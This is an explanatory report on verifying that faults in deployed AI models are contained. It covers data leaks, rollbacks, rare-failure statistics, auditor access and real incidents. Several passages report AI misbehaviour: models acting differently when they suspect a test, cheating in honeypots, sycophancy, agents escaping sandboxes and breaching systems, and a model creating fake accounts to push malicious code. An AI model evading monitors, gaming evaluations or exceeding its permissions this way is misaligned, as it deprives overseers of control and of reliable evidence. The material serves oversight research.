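# Verifying that a problem in a deployed AI model has been contained

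## What it means to say a problem is contained

An AI model's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions a programmer wrote. When a company finds that a deployed model leaks private data or acts in unintended ways, it usually changes something and announces a fix. Outsiders then have to judge whether the fix worked, which is harder than with ordinary software because the fault may be in several places at once, and the company controls only some of them.

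### How a model is made, served and changed

Language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn by predicting text. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it guess the next word or fragment of a word, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right guess more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. The resulting numbers, often many billions of them, are called weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint.

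After this initial training, the developer trains the model further, for instance on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. This stage is called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international team of researchers, attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to it. Developers also use post-training to correct faults, but the weights they adjust already hold whatever the initial training put there. Each text in the training data slightly changes a great many numbers in the weights, and the model uses the same numbers for everything else, so nobody can delete the text as a separate entry. Yet a model can sometimes reproduce such a text word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

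To serve a model, the developer loads copies of one checkpoint onto many machines and surrounds them with other software. The model receives a user's message together with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the developer. Many products add notes saved from the user's earlier sessions or documents from a retrieval store, a collection that the software searches when answering. Filters check the message and the answer, and logs record both. None of this changes the model's weights. A developer can rewrite a system prompt or tighten a filter within an hour, but has to train the model again to change what it has learned. Instead of retraining, the developer can do a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version of the model or its settings, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter people.

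Anyone investigating a fault therefore has to find out which component it came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists prompts, retrieved documents, memories, model versions, tool calls and third-party services among the things an incident can involve, and says the root cause may combine several. If a model reveals a confidential letter to a user, for example, deleting the letter from the retrieval store removes the source only if the model got it from there rather than from its weights.

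### Three kinds of problem, and an invented example

Leaked data, such as a name, a password or a page of a medical file, is the most definite kind of problem. Investigators know what text to look for, and a single appearance can do all the harm. Unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or an agent deleting files it should have left alone, has no specific text to search for. Any model may show it occasionally, so investigators have to ask how often it happens. A third kind of problem is knowledge that should not be available, such as a workable route to a dangerous pathogen, which a model may piece together from many harmless sources. Here investigators need to know how much a skilled and patient person can extract, and an average over ordinary users is of little use.

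Even a leak can be hard to establish. Some models learn from electronic health records to predict the next diagnosis, drug or procedure in a patient's history. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) points out that an accurate prediction may reflect either recall of one patient's record or knowledge of common patterns of care, because clinical events tend to occur together. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) sets out tests meant to distinguish the two in models that outsiders can only prompt. Predicting a diabetes drug after a diabetes diagnosis exposes nobody, but producing a name with a date of birth could.

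The following case is invented. Company A sells online access to a large language model. The model's training text mistakenly included a batch of hospital discharge letters. In March, a user pastes in the opening lines of one letter, and the model completes it with the patient's name, her date of birth and an HIV diagnosis. The user posts a screenshot. Company A had earlier compressed the large model into a smaller one and released the smaller model's weights. Thousands of people have downloaded them, and some have trained the smaller model further. Company B had trained its own model on several million of the large model's answers. The day after the screenshot appears, Company A adds a filter for the patient's name. Two weeks later, it puts a further-trained version of the large model online and announces that it has fixed the issue.

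### Four claims behind one announcement

That announcement could mean any of four things:

- The harm has stopped. Users of the online service no longer receive the letter.
- The cause is fixed. Company A knows how the letters got into its training data and has closed the route.
- The material is gone from the weights. No prompt and no further training will bring the letter back.
- No working copy remains anywhere, whether in a model or in a saved file.

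Each of these can be true while others are false. The filter can stop the harm while the weights still hold the letter, and a user who asks for the text with the name spelled backwards may still get it. Cleaning the training data protects the next model but leaves the current weights unchanged. Even if Company A completely removed the letter from its own weights, the small model on thousands of private machines would not change.

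Suppression stops a model from showing what its weights still hold. Unlearning goes further and aims to make the model behave as if certain data had never been in its training set.

An announcement by itself is weak evidence that a problem has been contained. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and classified organisations' responses as reported in news articles. The paper cautions that a reported response may be only a commitment, and that it did not verify whether anyone carried out the response or whether it helped. Its data therefore cannot show how often the responses worked.

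Computer security has older terms for part of this distinction. The current guide to handling security incidents from NIST, the US standards institute, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. In eradication, responders then remove whatever would let an intruder stay or return, by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and repairing the vulnerabilities that the attacker used. In recovery, they check that the backups are clean, restore normal operation and confirm that it has been restored.

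Containment in this sense means roughly that the harm has stopped. Eradication covers both the cause and the material, which is reasonable for malware because responders can list and delete the infected files. Under the guide, responders identify every affected host and service within the organisation, but this does not cover copies held by people outside it.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) applies the scheme to advanced AI models. It describes five kinds of correction, from blocking particular users, through limits on query rates, features and permitted uses, to shutting the model down. It also separates containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which repairs its root cause. In its example, a user has obtained a pathogen design from a model. Disabling the account may contain the incident. If the user has already circulated the design,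 containment has failed, although tighter access may still prevent similar misuse. The proposals cover only models whose developers control access, because the restrictions are largely unenforceable for openly released models. The 2023 scheme therefore did not cover two of the hardest parts of Company A's position, the screenshot and the downloaded weights.

Later writers have not used the security terms consistently. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents an incident-response system for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. It defines eradication as writing a rule that blocks similar incidents in future, and reports success rates above 90%. Writing such a rule may be all an agent's operator can do, but it removes nothing from the model. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, lists poisoned training data as one root cause that eradication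 should address. But for eradicating incidents in AI systems themselves, it refers readers to standard cybersecurity practice, which deals with files, accounts and software flaws.

NIST is more specific about recovery. In simple cases an organisation restores data from a backup, in harder ones it rolls back to an older version, and in the hardest it retrains the model completely. Earlier versions may share the fault, which makes a sound replacement harder to produce. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) similarly contrasts ordinary software, where recovery mostly means patching, with AI applications, which may also need retraining.

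There are no settled procedures for any of this yet. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked incident-response playbooks for AI third among the most cost-effective things the field could work on.

### The five parts of a containment claim

A containment claim is a statement that a named problem no longer occurs above a stated rate, in stated places, under stated kinds of use, as of a stated date. Company A might have written: "As of 1 April, the patient's letter, or any part of it that identifies her, appears in fewer than one in ten million answers from our online model, when users send ordinary requests or paste in the letter's opening lines." This is a much weaker claim than saying the problem is fixed, but somebody could test it.

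What counts as a failure depends on how the problem is worded. If Company A had listed only the patient's name, an answer giving her date of birth, hospital and diagnosis would pass. The other letters in the batch are a separate problem, which Company A's statement does not cover.

Rates need to be considered alongside volume. A service that gives 50 million answers a day could meet the limit of one in ten million and still release the letter five times a day. Overall privacy figures may also hide leakage concentrated among a few patients, as *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* notes. The rate across all patients could be very low even if the model released one woman's letter every time someone asked for it.

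Company A's sentence covers only one place, the online model, and two kinds of use, ordinary requests and one known trigger. It doesn't cover people who try to defeat the filter or people who train the model further, which anyone with released weights can do.

The date of the claim matters because both the measure and the model may be temporary. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between an emergency workaround that responders must remove within hours, one that lasts two weeks, and a permanent solution. A filter installed overnight may be any of these. Once Company A puts another checkpoint online, the tests behind the claim apply to a model that is no longer in use.

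### Where a problem can live, and who can look

Developers can make a new model from an existing model's weights or from its outputs. A descendant is any model made from another model's weights, whether by further training, merging, compression or copying. A descendant made by further training is called a fine-tune. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Company A's small model is a descendant of the large one, and Company B's model is a student. Whether the student learned anything about the letter depends on what the teacher's answers passed on to it. A problem can be in five places, including the files where people keep a model's answers.

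| Place | In the invented example | Who can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| The served system, with its prompts, filters and retrieval store | The online model and its new filter | Company A in full; users by sending queries |
| The weights, including old checkpoints and backups | The checkpoint that recited the letter, and its replacement | Company A, and any auditor it admits |
| Descendants | The small model and whatever people have built from it | Whoever holds a copy, for that copy |
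| Distilled students | Company B's model | Company B in full; others by sending queries, if it is on offer |
| Saved outputs | Company A's logs, the screenshot, Company B's training set | Whoever stores them |

Users see only the answers to their own questions, so if the online model does not complete the letter, they cannot tell whether a filter blocked the text or the weights no longer contain it. Company A can find out which, and it can search its logs for earlier leaks. But it cannot see the downloaded copies, and it can study Company B's model only from the outside, as any customer can.

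An auditor's view of a model depends on the access they are given. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering), and fine-tune it.

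Access to documents is separate from access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to code, data, documentation and deployment details. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically does not include the training data, so an auditor could have all of Company A's weights and still not know which letters to test for. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. They also treat time as a limit. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

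*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessors work from public information and public products. A hobbyist who has downloaded Company A's small model can therefore inspect it more closely than most assessors can inspect the large one.

How much deeper access helps an auditor depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained simulated auditors on more than a thousand small classifiers. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a view of the internals in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, but access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. An auditor checking a containment claim has to measure a rate and may also doubt the developer's evidence, so both findings are relevant. It is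 uncertain how far these results from small classifiers apply to large language models.

Goyal and colleagues also describe how little access external investigators can get after a serious incident. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

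Regulators see what a developer must report by law and whatever else they have the power to demand. The breach did not trigger mandatory reporting because California's SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Company A's leaked letter would not meet that definition either. A privacy regulator might well learn of the leak under data breach rules, but its first information would come from Company A.

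## What passing a test shows about the repaired model

Company A's simplest test of its new model is to paste in the letter's opening lines and read the answer. If the model recites the letter even once, the problem is not fixed, and a record of the exchange is enough to prove it. The dated claim, fewer than one leak in ten million answers, allows for an occasional leak. But if that claim were true, 1,000 tests would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of producing a leak, so even one is good reason to reject the claim.

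A clean run is weaker evidence than a failed one. A model that passes 1,000 tests may no longer be able to recite the letter, or it may still recite it once in 5,000 tries. Further passes lower the highest failure rate that is still plausible, but never to zero.

### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose the model fails on a share p of test prompts, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

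p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean tests, the exact formula gives a limit of 0.02995% and the rule of three gives 0.03%.

| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 100 million answers |
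|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far below these limits, or zero. But if a model passes 10,000 test prompts without a failure and gives 100 million answers a day, its developer cannot rule out 30,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take about 300 million tests without a failure. Supporting Company A's claim of one failure in ten million answers would take 30 million.

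Published safety tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 930. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect events never seen during development to become prominent in deployment because people use these models so much.

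### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have been looking for ways to estimate low failure rates without hundreds of millions of tests. In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, a model completes a line of security code that compares two secret tokens. The comparison should always take the same time, so the model fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The researchers trained the model further to make this failure rarer, but 2,000 runs of either version usually produced no failures, so they could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that it had.

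The ALE method estimates the repaired model's failure rate from about 1,000 labelled runs. The extra training changed the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. ALE reverses that change and keeps going in the same direction, past the original model, until failures are common enough to count. In one batch of 1,024 runs, 124 failed. ALE then uses the word probabilities in those failures to estimate how steeply the failure rate falls on the way back towards the repaired model. The repaired model's estimated failure rate is P × e^(−(a + 1)s), where P is the failure rate in the batch, a is the distance beyond the original model (counting the step from repaired to original as one), and s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate.

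This estimate assumes that the slope stays roughly the same along the whole path. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. The rates tested went down to about one in 100,000, which is still a hundred times the rate Company A claims. ALE also needs both checkpoints and their full word probabilities, which Company A has but its customers don't.

Other methods focus testing on answers that are already heading towards a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal states to judge which half-written answers are most likely to end badly, and sample more from those. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, an event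 with a chance of one in a million can be split into three steps with a chance of one in 100 each, and each step can be measured with a few hundred samples. The paper covers rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and describes plain sampling as infeasible in that range.

A developer may also want to know how risky the worst of many future prompts will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure a prompt's risk as the probability that it produces the unwanted answer, which can be well above zero even if the first attempt fails. They found that the highest probability p in a set of n prompts rises with n in a regular way, with −log(−log p) roughly linear in log n. They fit a line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger sets.

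In one study, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

### Prompts that differ from real use

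The limit from the rule of three applies only to the kind of prompt that the tester sampled. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test repeated than to 10,000 independent tests, and a limit calculated from English questions doesn't apply to users who write in Portuguese. The GPT-4o update that flattered users had passed OpenAI's tests before its release.

One remedy is to test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They cut off each earlier conversation after a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and used another model to grade the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same measurement on live traffic to check their forecasts.

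One study compared replayed conversations with a test that a developer might well choose after an incident, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For problems whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common 92% of the time. The known-bad prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, but it gives developers a strong reason not to judge a repair by the prompts that exposed the fault.

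Most rates forecast from the replays were within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst forecast, for a form of cheating the paper calls calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the replay environment and the live one, for instance in how software tools responded. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 problems whose rate changed substantially.

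The study could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared in at least about 0.003% of answers, which is 3,000 answers a day on a service that gives 100 million. The data also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so a similar sample would miss a hospital that uploads documents to Company A's model. Outside testers without access to private logs can use public collections of chats, which Williams and colleagues found less accurate but still informative.

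### Repairs that cover only the reported case

If Company A trains its model to refuse the opening lines in the March screenshot, the model will probably pass a test made of those lines. It may still complete the letter from the second paragraph or in French translation, or recite another letter from the same batch. Testers can check for this with held-out variants, which are prompts they write before the repair and keep from whoever trains the model or writes the filter. Once the developer uses a variant to improve the repair, it no longer counts as held out, and the testers need a new one.

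Some evidence suggests that repairs based on incidents carry over to production. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a long-running model after problems arose, then turned the observed failures into adversarial tests. It reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is consistent with the poor result for known-bad prompts, because a developer can build a much broader test from an incident than a replay of the original prompt. It suggests that the breadth of the variants matters a great deal.

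Sampling ordinary traffic gives almost no protection against a user who is trying to get the letter out, because that user does not choose prompts at random. Suppose one unusual prompt produces the letter once in 1,000 tries. The prompt may be so rare in ordinary traffic that the average failure rate is negligible. But by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, anyone who knows the prompt can send it 3,000 times and have a 95% chance of getting the letter. A developer therefore also has to search for failures deliberately.

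Searching for realistic examples of a rare behaviour is hard to automate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples answers until some show the behaviour and then trains the model on those. The baseline needs some failures to start with, and a tester lacks these when the failure is very rare.

A failed search has no natural equivalent of the 3/n bound, because nobody knows what share of the possible attacks the searchers tried. A developer can instead report the effort, as in "Four experienced testers spent 200 hours with the online model, could read its filter rules, and did not recover the letter." Readers can then judge roughly what an attacker would have to exceed, which they couldn't do from "Our red team found no issues."

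### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which has become harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended, in 96% of cases. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that the figure comes from one test, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

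A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looks at Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a reviewer with access to the model's internals judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

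Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may therefore fail the test and still behave well with users.

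An informal experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot, a test that offers the model an obvious chance to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line also hints at the purpose of the test, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws. A developer that had tested a repair only on honeypots would therefore have been misled about how the model behaved on the coding task. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

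It can be hard to tell afterwards why a model's behaviour improved, as a case from July 2026 shows. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested.

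More runs of the same test would not resolve this. If a newer model passed all 43 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 7%, well below Mythos 5's 21%. But that limit would apply only to its behaviour in this exercise. If the model had recognised the exercise as a test, a limit based on a million runs would still apply only to the exercise. Tests that resemble real use are more helpful. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test in the replayed ChatGPT conversations about as often as in live traffic, and much less often than in traditional tests.

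### Live traffic and the old model as evidence

A developer can also check the repaired model's answers to real users. Company A's model gives 50 million answers a day. If the company checks every answer for the letter for one day and finds nothing, the rule of three gives a limit of about one in 17 million, which is enough to support its claim for ordinary requests on that day's traffic. Hardly any of those users will have pasted in the letter's opening lines, though, so Company A has to test that part of the claim separately. Monitoring also finds a leak only after the model has produced it, and by then a user has received it unless the check runs before delivery.

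If the detector catches only a share d of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(d × n). A detector that misses half of all leaks would raise Company A's limit to about one in eight million, and one clean day would no longer be enough. Searching for the patient's exact name is easy, but a program that must recognise any identifying paraphrase will miss some. When AISI counted attempts by models to cheat in its tests, it checked its monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and still treated the counts as lower bounds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes similar checks on the company's internal monitoring, including tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

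The search also has to cover the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the scan had missed, which it came across while gathering material for an outside reviewer. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first, mainly because it did not depend on guessing correctly where to look.

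Suppose Company A runs the same 1,000 held-out prompts through the old checkpoint and the repaired model. The old model leaks the letter 40 times and the new one never does, so the leak rate has fallen from about 4% to below 0.3%, by a factor of roughly 13 or more. The old model's failures also show that the test can detect the problem. If both versions had passed, the test would have provided no evidence about the repair, as with the 2,000 clean runs in the security-code example.

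Live monitoring can miss what capable agents do. In tests that AISI published in December, according to 凤凰网科技, models tried to get out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. A leaked letter is visible in the model's answer, but when an agent can conceal what it has done, a log with no alarms is weaker evidence of containment than it was a year ago.

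## Rolling back to an earlier version

A developer that cannot yet show that its repaired model is sound may restore the previous version instead. This is fast because the old checkpoint already exists, and the developer knows from real use roughly how it behaves. But a rollback changes only which model the developer serves. At best, it supports the claim that the harm has stopped, and only if the old version lacked the fault and the switch reached every user.

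### What each step establishes

A careful rollback has six steps, and the evidence from each one is limited.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault and date its start | The fault is real, and a particular change came just before it | Whether that change was the cause |
| Limit the damage with a prompt or filter change | The symptom is rarer for now | The weights, and requests that the new wording does not cover |
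| Choose an earlier checkpoint | The old version passes a test that the faulty one fails | Faults that both versions share |
| Move the traffic | The developer's routing software now points to the old version | Products and customers with separate settings |
| Confirm the switch in every region and product | Each service on the developer's list runs the old version | Services missing from the list, and all copies outside the company |
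| Repeat the tests on the live service | The failure rate is below some limit for prompts like those in the test | Other kinds of prompt |

Developers usually change the prompt first, and that change may still be in place when they restore the old checkpoint. Tests of the live service then measure the combined effect of both changes. To find out whether the old checkpoint contains the problem by itself, developers have to test it with its original prompt, ideally alongside the faulty version.

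### OpenAI's flattery update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained a faulty version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and later rolled it back. Since launching the model in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each combining several post-training changes.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores the model learns to raise during post-training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

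Before launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked fine. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

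The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

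OpenAI rolled back the update in stages. On Tuesday, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and paying subscribers were still waiting, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that the old version was running for everyone by late Tuesday.

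The lack of a sycophancy test also weakened the evidence that the rollback had worked. OpenAI had no established measurement to repeat on both versions, and it did not report how often either one flattered users. It later said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.

### What outsiders could confirm

After the rollback, outsiders could see that ChatGPT was answering differently. When CNN (2025) asked whether it thought the reporter was a god, it replied that there was no evidence that any human is a deity. By the formula for clean runs, a single good answer rules out only failure rates above 95%. The check was also much easier than some of the conversations that had gone wrong. One user had reported talking to the faulty version for an hour before it began insisting that he was a divine messenger.

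Outsiders also could not separate the effect of the old checkpoint from that of the new prompt. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) interpreted the prompt change as a temporary fix, but OpenAI did not say whether it had removed the new wording. It also identified the restored version only as the previous one.

Four former chief technologists and technology advisers of US government agencies reviewed the case three months later in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). They found that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged independent verification. One question they left open was what testing the company had done to check that the fixes had worked.

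### Faults outside the weights

Restoring old weights helps only if the fault is in the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a month in which Claude gave worse answers because of faults in the software that served it. Anthropic offers Claude through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on three kinds of chip.

From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users were affected more than the average. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Separately, a configuration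 error on some chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug disrupted the model's choice of the next word.

Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own services and Vertex AI by 16 September, but the Bedrock rollout was still under way when it published the postmortem on 17 September. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), had already announced on 12 September that the company had deployed mitigations for every cause and saw no ongoing issues. The discrepancy probably mattered little in practice, since misrouting had peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The status page may have covered only Anthropic's own services, but a Bedrock customer would still have been wrong to take it as confirmation that the fix had arrived there.

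A fault may also lie in a product built around an unchanged model. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, the company traced complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which it fixed on 10 April.
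- On 16 April it added a prompt instruction to keep answers short, which it removed on 20 April.

The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude, was never affected, so someone who tested Claude only through the API would have found nothing wrong before or after the repairs.

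In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began producing antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement from Grok's developer, xAI, which said that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company tested the instructions to find the lines responsible, removed the old code, restructured the rest of the system and published the new system prompt.

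Publishing a prompt lets outsiders inspect it. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, users reading Grok's public prompt noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI removed it after they pointed it out. But readers of a published prompt cannot confirm that Grok is running only that text. The July instructions came in through another part of the software, so someone reading the main prompt might never have seen them. xAI also went well beyond restoring an earlier state by restructuring the whole system, so evidence about the old Grok would not fully apply to the new one.

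### Whether the earlier version was sound

The restored version may have kept a milder form of the fault if more than one update caused it. Engadget reported that Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the flattery, but OpenAI described rolling back only one. OpenAI described the restored version's answers only as "more balanced".

Company A has a worse problem because the discharge letters entered its model during initial training, so every later checkpoint may hold them. To be sure of having weights without the letters, Company A would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on them. That checkpoint might be too unfinished to serve, and Company A would then have to repeat most of the training.

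Sometimes an earlier version works only because something in it hides the fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most probable next word. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. That exposed a deeper bug, which the workaround had been hiding, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Rolling back the change restored the workaround. Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and worked with the compiler's engineers on the underlying bug. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the problem in that model.

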